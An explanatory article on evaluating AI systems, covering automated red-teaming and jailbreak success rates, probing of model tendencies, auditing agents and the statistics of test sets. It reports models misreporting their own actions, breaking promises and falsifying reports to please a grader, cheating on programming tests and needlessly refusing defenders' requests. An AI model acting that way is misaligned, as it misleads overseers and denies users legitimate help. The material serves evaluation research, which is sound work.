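Rainbow Teaming, a method that Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps its attacks varied by storing them in a grid. The rows might be kinds of harm and the columns styles of attack, and each cell holds the best attack found so far for that combination. The program takes an attack from one cell and has a language model rewrite it for another. The new version replaces the one already there only if the judge prefers it. Because the judge compares attacks only within a cell, a very successful attack can't displace those in other cells. Testers can report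 how many cells contain a successful attack, which a single success rate doesn't show. Like a grid of test cases, though, the method covers only the categories that people chose.

Automated searches also tend to find mistakes in the judge, since these earn the same reward as real failures. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), none of the human participants could get a reply that a classifier rated more likely toxic than not, but the automated search could. In one of its successes, Llama 2 replied that cats can't be friends with humans because they aren't sentient. The classifier gave this reply a 99% probability of being toxic, though few people would call it toxic. Testers should therefore have people check a sample of the successes before reporting a failure rate or retraining the model.

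In newer tools, an agent runs the whole search. A person describes the goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses and combines methods of attack and writes the report. Auditing agents use a similar loop to study a model's tendencies. Testers have also moved from single messages to longer conversations. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) found that single-message and conversation tests ranked leading commercial models differently and exposed different failures, so neither can replace the other.

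### Success over repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A success rate of 1% per attempt therefore gives a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts. In Gray Swan's competition of November 2026, the rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most robust of 24 models, GPT-6.1 Terra, to 11.4% for the least robust, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The formula gives these chances of at least one success:

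| Rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 11.4% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. Suppose testers send 100 different harmful requests to each of two systems, and both fail 1% of the time on average. The first has a 1% chance of failing on every request, and the second always fails on one request and never on the others. If the testers repeat each request 100 times, the first system will fail at least once on about 63 of the requests, and the second on only one.

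Red-teamers also differ in how often they succeed. One tally on Gray Swan's tracker covers 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of those messages succeeded. If every message had that chance, a person who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one success. But only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded. Some of the others probably sent very few messages, but skill and persistence probably matter as well.

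Published comparisons sometimes ignore the number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established one. The new method was counted as successful if any of 392 responses to a request succeeded, while the established method had only one response. Even a method that worked 1% of the time would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

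Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B 160 undisguised harmful requests, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In another study, which used a slightly different judge, the best of 17 published attack methods scored 88% on the same model. Much of a complicated attack's apparent power may therefore come from the number of tries, so testers should compare it with simple repetition.

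Testers also need to say what they count as an attempt. Gray Swan counts individual messages in the tally above. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) counts chats in an earlier competition, where about one in 25 produced a violation. All 50 agents in that competition failed at least once, so a report could truthfully give the failure rate as about 4% of chats or 100% of agents.

Cost is another possible measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to break a model's safeguards reliably. The estimates for four leading models differed by a factor of more than a hundred. This measure accounts for attacks that need many attempts. However, prices change, and a skilled attacker may find a cheaper method than the testers did.

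### When refusing is the failure

A model that refuses every request will pass a red-teaming exercise that counts only harmful answers, but it would be useless and, in some fields, less safe. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes a neglected failure in which a model denies help to people protecting computer systems. Defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. For example, a security team may run a port scan to find which entrances to a network are open so it can close them.

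*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the company Scale AI grades requests and responses in red-teaming. Graders first score how harmful the request is without seeing the response, because a harmless response could make the request look innocent and a dangerous one could make it look malicious. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who receives a working program still has to find a target, while one who receives only an explanation also has to write the program.

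The two scores together determine how serious the failure is. A working scanner for software weaknesses is a medium failure if the user asked to check their own code and a critical one if the user named somebody else's system. Graders consider the whole conversation, because several harmless-looking answers may add up to a working tool. They also ignore cover stories and score what the user asked for.

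Scale's testers look for needless refusals by writing four versions of a prompt on one topic, each riskier than the last, and checking whether the model becomes more cautious in response. A model that refuses even the legitimate version has failed. The same design would work for an image generator. A tester could request an anatomical diagram for a school lesson, then progressively less acceptable pictures of the human body, and record where the refusals begin.

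In September 2026, Scale also tested six models on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The worst, a model with downloadable weights, gave a harmful answer to 44% of them. All the leading closed models were below 16%, and the best two below 1%. These figures don't measure how often the same models refused requests from defenders, which a buyer would also need to know. The prompts were fixed single messages, so the rates may be higher against an attacker who can adapt.

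### Common standards

Critics object that red teams don't share a definition of success. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged this in 2022, writing that they had worked in isolation and calling for common standards on who should attack models and what counts as a successful attack. In their own study, reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Agreement was 0.32 on a multi-rater version of kappa, and rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to yes or no.

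*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the others took a definition from earlier work or counted as harmful whatever the grading model labelled harmful.

Wan and colleagues then gave the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama models to eight automatic graders. One grader reported attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while another reported 3.5% and 7.7%. A paper could therefore call Llama 3 safer or more dangerous than Llama 2, depending on which grader it used. A human grader found little difference between the models, with rates of 4.2% and 5.0%.

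Some of the disagreement came from errors, such as treating a refusal as harmful because it mentioned bombs. Some came from graders that used different criteria. If a model responds to a request for fake news with an obvious joke, a grader that checks only for refusals will count a successful attack, but one that requires plausible harm will not. The human labels came from a single person, so they are only one reasonable standard. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they count as harm and consider reporting results from more than one grader when they compare models.

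The requests may not be harmful either. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that a published study had classed as forbidden political activity under OpenAI's policy. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for only one. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable, so much of the high "success" rate in this category came from models answering questions they were allowed to answer.

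One reply to the criticism is that computer security already has methods AI testers can adopt. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red-teaming is a specialised development of security red-teaming. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its software security guidelines, sets out eight phases in its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from planning and mapping possible points of attack to reporting and repair. A shared procedure makes exercises easier to repeat, but each team still has to decide what counts as harm.

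### Examples or rates?

A second criticism is that red-teaming finds failures but doesn't measure how common they are. Testers choose inputs because they expect them to fail, so a 40% failure rate in red-teaming doesn't mean ordinary users will see failures 40% of the time. The rate also depends on the testers' skill and when they stop.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many red-teaming exercises aren't meant to measure how often a system fails. They are meant to show that a failure can happen, and one example is enough to disprove a claim that a system never reveals private addresses. An example can also reveal a kind of failure nobody had thought to include in a benchmark. Developers can then investigate its cause and write a fixed test that checks whether a repair still works in later versions.

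Chouldechova and colleagues advise testers who want a rate to define the population first: which harmful goals they are sampling from, what the attacker knows and can do, how many attempts each goal gets and which responses count as success. Testers can then run the same search with the same budget on two systems. The resulting rate applies to that kind of attacker, so estimating how often ordinary users meet the failure would still require a sample of ordinary requests.

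A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret than one that does, because the next attempt might have succeeded. Testers can at least report how hard they looked. For example, FAR.AI reports finding no universal jailbreak (a method that gets past the safeguards for many different requests) below an estimated cost of $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer learns much more from this than from "no failures found", although a later attacker with a better idea might need far less money.

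## How are a model's tendencies probed?

Red-teaming can show that a system sometimes misbehaves, but not how it usually behaves. Testers use behavioural probing to find that out.

A model's tendencies can differ greatly from its abilities. For *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), researchers asked Google's image generator Imagen 4 for ten pictures of a software engineer, and none showed a woman. When they used prompts meant to encourage diversity, nine in ten pictures did.

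One success is often enough to show that a model has an ability, but a tendency is a rate, so measuring it takes many situations and several runs of each. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) ran each of 50 test scenarios five times. Some scenarios almost always produced the target behaviour and others almost never did, but those in between gave very different scores from one run to the next. A single run of such a scenario is weak evidence, and even a hundred runs would not show how the model behaves in other scenarios.

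Researchers also use "probing" to mean training a small classifier to read information from a network's internal activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. This can reveal things that the outputs don't. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a case in which Anthropic monitored the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5% of the sampled episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was taking account of how its work would be graded, although the model never mentioned this in writing. Behavioural probing relies on outputs, so outsiders can use most of its methods on closed models.

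### Asking a model about itself

The easiest way to look for a tendency is to ask the model. In 2022, Perez and colleagues had language models write 154 sets of questions about a model's views and behaviour. The researchers found that larger models more often repeated a user's opinions back to them.

Models can write good test questions. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), a model wrote questions about 70 kinds of decision, from raising somebody's credit limit to accepting a returned purchase. In 405 ratings, people gave the questions an average of 4.76 out of 5 for quality. But a model's answer to a clear, sensible question can still have little to do with how the model behaves elsewhere.

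In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) took statements from established questionnaires built for people, covering empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They turned each suitable statement into 16 situations in which a user asks for advice on choosing between two actions. In one, the user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. After three people checked every situation, 2,262 remained. For each of these, ten other people chose the better action, and each of 25 models gave advice 20 times. A judge model matched each reply to one of the two actions.

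All the models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the situations used for this comparison. These results do not necessarily conflict, because there is no rule for converting a rating of 3 out of 7 into a share of impulsive recommendations. A stronger sign of a mismatch is that the self-ratings often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice than others.

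Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked whether the questionnaires were too general. The Big Five, the personality test researchers use most often on language models, has items such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". Even in people, such broad traits only weakly predict particular actions. The researchers compared the Big Five with questions about one specific behaviour, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a risky card game.

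They tested 11 models under about 54 conditions each, varying the temperature, the seed and the standing instructions. A positive correlation means, for example, that a model played more carefully in the conditions in which it had declared more caution. For the first three tasks below, the Big Five's best correlations were no higher than 0.07. The specific questions did much better, as long as they were in the same conversation as the task:

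| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the models gave fairly similar answers to the questions in both set-ups, but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. The questions had apparently influenced the behaviour they were supposed to predict. For implicit bias, the models produced more stereotyped associations in conditions where they declared a stronger intention to avoid them.

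Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive overall correlation between their answers and their behaviour when the questions and tasks were in separate conversations. A company using a questionnaire to predict behaviour with customers would have to separate them in this way. Questionnaires can therefore suggest which behaviours to test, but they can't replace testing them.

### Comparing stated probabilities with choices

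A model's answers may match its behaviour better when the questions are about the world rather than about itself. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a model's answers about an uncertain fact agree with its choices. The facts were whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result.

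For each of 500 cases of each kind, a model answered 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the fact was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Some of the decisions were bets that would win r points if the fact was true and lose one point if it was false. If p is the probability that the fact is true, the expected gain is

pr − (1 − p),

which is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). A model that gives a probability of 40% should therefore accept a bet that wins two points, since the threshold is 33%. It should make the same choice when a prompt simply tells it to act above 33%, or says that missing a true case is twice as costly as a false alarm.

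Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all of a model's answers on a case with a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

log(P(yes) / P(no)) = a + b log(z / (1 − z)).

The values of a and b set where and how sharply the model switches from no to yes. The researchers estimated these values on some cases. On new cases, they inferred z from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

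For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated probability was over 90% as useful for these predictions as all the other answers together. Weaker models were less predictable. They were also often more reluctant to act when a decision was presented as a bet, even with equivalent stakes, but this effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

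A simple risk formula with a cutoff would also pass this test, so passing doesn't show that a model has beliefs in any richer sense. Smolin and Wilder claim only that the idea of a belief helps predict what capable models do. The belief can also change from run to run. In an experiment with two models, about half the variation in the probabilities given for the same case depended on the reasoning the model happened to write first. A tester comparing a model's stated probability with its choice should therefore collect both after the same reasoning or average over many runs.

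These results are consistent with the failure of the questionnaires. A model can estimate a patient's risk from the record and use the same estimate in its decision, but it may have no comparable source of information about how often it gives impulsive advice.

### Auditing agents

Some tendencies appear only in longer exchanges or when a model has tools to use, and writing such situations by hand is slow. Anthropic's open-source program Petri has a language model, the auditor, act them out. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops it, and Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes an audit in which the auditor plays someone at the start of a manic episode:

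1. The tester writes a short instruction that describes the situation and what to look for.
2. The auditor writes the standing instructions for the target and opens the conversation. Here, the user hasn't slept for two days and wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada.
3. The target replies, and the auditor writes the next message. If the target has called a tool, the auditor can invent the result.
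4. The auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. The target keeps no record of the abandoned attempt.
5. A judge model reads the transcript and gives scores from 1 to 10 for qualities such as sycophancy, with references to particular messages. It also scores the audit itself, for example for how realistic the situation was.

Suppose the target urges the user to talk to someone before leaving. The auditor can go back, leave out the savings, and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. If the target now helps, its earlier caution may have been shallow. But the new request has fewer warning signs, so helping is more reasonable. Retrying also makes the audit more like red-teaming, since the target has several chances to fail.

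Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compared models on 181 situations. Two auditors ran each one, and three judges scored every transcript, which gave 1,086 sets of scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both since replaced, had the best results. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions that nobody had requested and then misdescribing them when asked. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because they depend on how many situations give the model an opportunity to misbehave. For example, if only 20 of the 181 offered a chance to deceive someone, a model that took every chance would still be honest in 89% of the situations overall.

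A low score can also mean that the model did not notice an opportunity to act. Anthropic's researchers rewrote situations to make them more realistic, partly so that models would be less likely to recognise a test. Several models then took less initiative. The transcripts suggested that this happened because some models overlooked the opportunities, which now came later and were surrounded by routine material. Testers should check that a model noticed the opportunity before they conclude that it showed restraint.

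Anthropic explains that testers can change the auditor and the target separately in Petri's third version. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that runs the target inside a real coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, with the agent's own instructions and tools. The result then applies to the product customers use, not just to the model in an invented setting.

The third version of Petri also includes Bloom, which measures one behaviour in depth. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the tester describes a behaviour in ordinary language, and Bloom writes the situations and the scoring rubric. Petri's auditor then runs the conversations, and its judge scores them. For the original version of Bloom, Gupta and colleagues reported the share of conversations that scored at least 7 out of 10 for the behaviour.

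To check the method, Bloom's developers gave models secret instructions to behave in ten unusual ways and compared each with the same model without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model showed the behaviour just as often. The best judge model's scores also correlated at 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. These results are encouraging, but a behaviour that a model has been told to display may be easier to detect than one that arose by itself in training.

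The choice of auditor greatly affected the scores. One model had instructions to become more and more cheerful. On average, it scored about one point higher than the ordinary model when GPT-5 was the auditor, and about six points higher with the other auditors. A low rate can therefore result from an unskilled auditor, so testers should compare only models tested by the same auditor. As with red-teaming, the rates don't show how often ordinary users will see the behaviour.

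### Separating two motives

Sometimes a model's behaviour fits two explanations equally well. For example, in reinforcement learning, a model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it expects its automatic grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards what people want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what a model believed about the grader. They chose harmless features of code, such as whether a Python program builds a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. They made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, while the second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents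 never describe how an AI model responds to the preferences, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the measure is

gap = comprehension rate of the first copy − comprehension rate of the second copy.

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with the users. The two parties' preferences must be opposed because, in early experiments where the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. The researchers used training instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might recognise such a prompt as a test or not believe it.

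Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please different parties: the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. They attribute this to that version's training, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader. Even so, a small gap is hard to interpret, and a change in the gap from one version of a model to another is better evidence.

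The researchers found such a change in OpenAI's o3 when they tested unreleased versions from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. This time, the documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as taking opposite sides on whether to put finishing the job ahead of honesty.

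| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports.

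The method also worked on models from outside the team. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models in a way that taught them to cheat on programming tests. On short programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The evidence on how the tendency changes during ordinary training comes from only one run, and most of the tasks were short. The extra training may also have changed the models in unintended ways. If a new model showed no gap, a tester couldn't easily tell whether the grader had no effect on its behaviour or it had failed to learn what the documents said. Outsiders can't use the method on a closed model unless its developer lets them train it.

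### Who appears when the prompt says "a doctor"?

A prompt such as "a doctor" leaves the doctor's sex, age and skin colour to the image generator. One picture can't show a bias, since any doctor it shows must have some combination of these traits. The tester generates many pictures with different seeds, counts how often each group appears and compares the counts with a reference. People or a classifier have to judge each figure's sex or race by appearance, so the counts describe perceived sex or race.

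The result of a test for bias in an image generator can depend on what the pictures are compared with. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of such tests, describes two common choices, an equal share for each group and the makeup of the real workforce. Suppose that 5 of 100 pictures of "a lawyer" show a Black person. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) gives the share of American lawyers who are Black as 5%, so the generator matches the profession. Compared with the American population, which is about 14% Black, it shows too few. The same paper uses American statistics but doesn't recommend accuracy as the goal, because accurate pictures can also reinforce stereotypes. American statistics would also be of little use to a user in Lagos who types "a lawyer".

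The choice of reference can reverse a ranking, as the results for nurses in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) show. Men made up 35% of the nurses drawn by OpenAI's GPT-image-1 and 40% to 42% of those drawn by three versions of Stable Diffusion. The study calls GPT-image-1's result better, which makes sense if the reference is the real workforce, where men are a small minority. If the reference is an equal split, GPT-image-1 is the worst of the four.

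The difference may be due to chance. The figure for GPT-image-1 comes from only 20 pictures, so with the margin of error, the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 56%. Imagen 4's ten pictures of software engineers all showed men, but that sample is also too small to be strong evidence. A generator that drew women 20% of the time would still produce ten men in a row about one time in nine.

A test can also hide how far a model exaggerates real differences. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) compares the sex of the person a generator draws for an occupation with American labour statistics for 2025. Figures were available for eight of the occupations drawn as female, and in seven of these the share of women was above the 47.1% average for all jobs. The study counts a picture as matching the stereotype if it shows the sex that is in the majority in that job. A generator that drew only women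 for a job that is 55% female would therefore match every time, even though it had exaggerated the majority from 55% to 100%. Testers should report the shares of men and women as well as which sex is in the majority.

A developer who replaces a generator with a faster version can use the old version as the reference. This avoids having to choose a population, but any skew in the old version becomes part of the reference. *DefaultShift* (2026) uses this comparison and corrects for chance differences between sets of pictures. If a generator draws men half the time, two sets of 20 pictures from it will differ in their share of men by about 13 percentage points on average. *DefaultShift* estimates this chance difference by repeatedly taking pairs of samples from the old version's pictures, then subtracts it from the measured difference.

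### Does the behaviour reveal a disposition?

A tester usually wants to conclude that a model has a disposition, a stable tendency that will also appear in untested situations. Critics object that the behaviour may come from the test itself. For example, in *Beyond the Name* (2026), nine models compared pairs of résumés that differed in signs of the applicants' ethnic background. When the models had to choose one applicant, in one comparison they appeared to select some groups only 39% as often as the comparison group, which would suggest severe discrimination. When a tie was allowed, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. When forced to choose, the models had mostly picked whichever applicant came first.

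Taubenfeld and colleagues also told models to commit to one action. Even when people were evenly divided about what to do, each model gave the same advice in over 90% of its replies on average. This result applies when a user insists on a clear recommendation. Without the instruction, some models might have set out both options, so a tester should run the situations with and without it.

Wording can mislead testers as well, so they usually put the same question in several ways. If a model favours its own maker's products in 18 of 20 phrasings, the tendency probably doesn't depend on the wording, but if it does so in only three, the finding is limited to those three phrasings. Reporting the spread across phrasings as well as the average shows how much the result depends on wording.

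Role-play is harder to rule out. A model told a dramatic story about its imminent shutdown may behave like a character in that story, and a model given a persona may describe itself differently without acting differently. When Kocielnik and colleagues gave their models 30 personas, the models' self-descriptions mostly became more consistent between conversations. However, none of the nine models whose answers had failed to predict their behaviour improved enough to pass that test.

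A matched pair can serve as a control, for example the same story with a routine restart in place of the shutdown. If the model behaves just as dramatically, the shutdown was not the cause. Højmark and colleagues used a similar control. They also tested conflicts between the preferences of users, those of OpenAI's leadership and the requirements of an invented European law, without mentioning the grader. The differences in behaviour between paired versions of these tests changed little during o3's training, while the differences in tests involving the grader grew, so the model had not simply become more responsive to anybody's preferences.

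The most demanding reply is to predict what the model will do in situations unlike those already tested. Smolin and Wilder fitted their formula to two of their three subjects and used it to predict decisions in the third. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for the weaker ones. For a tendency such as sycophancy, a tester could measure it in conversations about medicine and history, then write down the expected rate for legal questions before running those. If the prediction fails, the tester should claim a tendency only for the subjects tested.

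## How many tests are enough, and how can the tests be checked?

A test set contains only a small sample of the prompts a system could receive, so another sample would give a somewhat different score. Testers can calculate how large that difference is likely to be, and therefore how many cases they need. But even a large test set may be unable to detect a particular fault. Testers can check for this by planting a fault and seeing whether the tests detect it.

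### The margin of error

Suppose a system passes 400 of 500 test cases, a score of 80%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the cases as a random draw from a much larger collection of possible cases. The score is then an estimate of how the system would do on the whole collection. If the score is p and the n cases are independent, the standard error, which measures the typical sampling error, is

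SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a score of 80% on 500 cases, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, in this case from 76.5% to 83.5%. If testers repeated the test many times with new cases, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true score. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases.

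A comparison of two systems has a wider margin, because both scores contain error. If a second system scores 77% on 500 other cases, the difference of 3 points has a margin of about 5 points either way, so chance could easily explain it. Giving both systems the same cases helps, since systems tend to fail on the same ones. If r is the correlation between their results,

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

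With r = 0.5, the margin falls to 3.6 points, which is still too wide to say which system is better. In one of Miller's examples, which ignores variation between runs, a tester needs about 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 3 points. With one answer per question and the variation Miller assumes in another example, the same formula gives about 3,900 questions.

### Ten runs of one prompt are not ten prompts

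Running each prompt several times reduces only part of the error. For n prompts with K runs each,

variance of the score = (V + W/K) / n.

V measures how much the prompts differ in difficulty, and W how much the results of a single prompt vary between runs. Extra runs reduce the effect of W, but only new prompts reduce the effect of V. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, which makes V 1/12 and W 1/6. The formula then gives these margins:

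| Design | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 500 prompts, one run each | 4.4 points |
| 50 prompts, ten runs each | 8.8 points |
| 50 prompts, unlimited runs | 8.0 points |

The first two designs both produce 500 outputs, but a tester who treated the outputs from 50 prompts as 500 independent results would report half the real margin of error. Repeated runs are still the only way to learn how reliably a system handles a particular prompt, and an aggregated oracle has to judge that reliability.

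Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make results steadier. At temperature zero, a model that used to get a true-or-false question right 60% of the time always gets it right, and a model that used to get it right 40% of the time always gets it wrong. In the example, W falls to zero but V rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The margin for a single run stays the same, and the tester can no longer reduce it by adding runs.

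Questions that share a passage or a template are also worth less than independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error:

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄).

Here s_i and s_j are the scores on two different questions from the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. If questions in a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. For Anthropic's models on DROP, the error grew from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The error nearly doubled on a set of 250 mathematics problems translated into several languages, but grew by just a tenth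 on another reading test.

The 360 cases in the sycophancy grid use 30 questions. If the results depended only on the question, those cases would provide no more information than 30 independent ones.

### When no test fails

After n independent runs without a failure, the tester can ask how high the failure rate p could still be. The usual limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

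(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np) = 0.05

np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n.

No failures in 300 runs is therefore still consistent with a failure rate of about 1%. For a service with ten million conversations a day, the limits are:

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

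On a service that handles ten million conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations would happen about ten times a day. Testers would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 10,000 runs, the chance would be about 1%.

The rule also assumes that the oracle detects every failure. If a judge model detects only 60% of them, 300 runs with no detected failures are consistent with a failure rate of about 1.7%.

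These limits hold only for the population that the tester sampled. Three hundred English conversations about billing without a failure put no limit on the failure rate in Portuguese, or on questions about medicines. A grid of chosen cells also isn't a random sample of real use. Suppose a system fails 12% of medical cases and 1% of cases on each of five other topics. Its average failure rate over the grid is 2.8%, but if only 2% of users' questions are medical, the rate they experience is about 1.2%, provided that the cases within each topic resemble what users ask. Testers can correct the average by weighting each topic by its share of real use, but this doesn't account for topics they left out.

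### Choosing the most informative questions

Many questions in a large benchmark reveal little about a particular model, because it is almost certain to get them right or wrong. Adaptive selection, a method from computerised exams for people, uses the answers so far to choose the next question. It usually relies on item response theory, which gives each question a difficulty b and a value a for how sharply it separates weaker systems from stronger ones. A system of ability θ answers correctly with probability

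P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

and the answer provides information about θ equal to

I = a²P(1 − P).

If a is 1, a question with a 50% chance of success provides 0.25 units of information, and one with a 95% chance provides about a fifth as much.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes a method that starts with an estimate of a model's ability, selects the most informative question for that estimate, updates the estimate and repeats. The paper also shows why one small subset of questions can't suit every model. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark, the most informative questions were very easy early in a model's training and very difficult at the end.

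*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites a method that needs up to 90% fewer questions. It also notes that these methods typically need a bank of questions whose a and b are already known, which a new benchmark may not have. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) warns that the selected questions may no longer represent the full benchmark. If every model gets questions it has about a 50% chance of answering correctly, all the models will score close to 50%, so the tester has to report each model's estimated ability instead of its score.

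Adaptive selection is a poor way to look for rare failures. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) compares it with choosing one informative subset for all models, and first discards questions on which the models' results hardly differ. Discarding these questions makes sense for ranking models, but it can remove a dangerous request that every model so far has refused and that the next model might comply with. Testers who shorten a safety benchmark this way should keep some of the discarded questions in every run.

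### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Few testers can run a test three million times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts rare failures from a few hundred prompts by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a failure. Two prompts may both get a harmless reply even though one would get a harmful reply once in 100 runs and the other once in a million.

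Their method has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of prompts.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, either from the probabilities the model gives to its tokens or by running the prompt many times.
3. Fit a curve to the ten highest values.
4. Extend the curve to the number of prompts expected in use.

If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, the curve is

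−log Q(n) = C n^(−k),

where C and k come from the fit. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The natural logarithms, without their minus signs, are 9.2 and 6.9, a drop of a quarter. If the value drops by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase, one prompt in 10,000 will be above 0.56% and one in 100,000 above 2.1%. The tester should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to fail about 2% of the time, even if every output in the original sample was harmless.

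Jones and colleagues tested the method on model-written prompts seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 prompts, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the whole sample.

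Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but ignores other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers ran prompts repeatedly on Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted every reply that contained a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half its runs.

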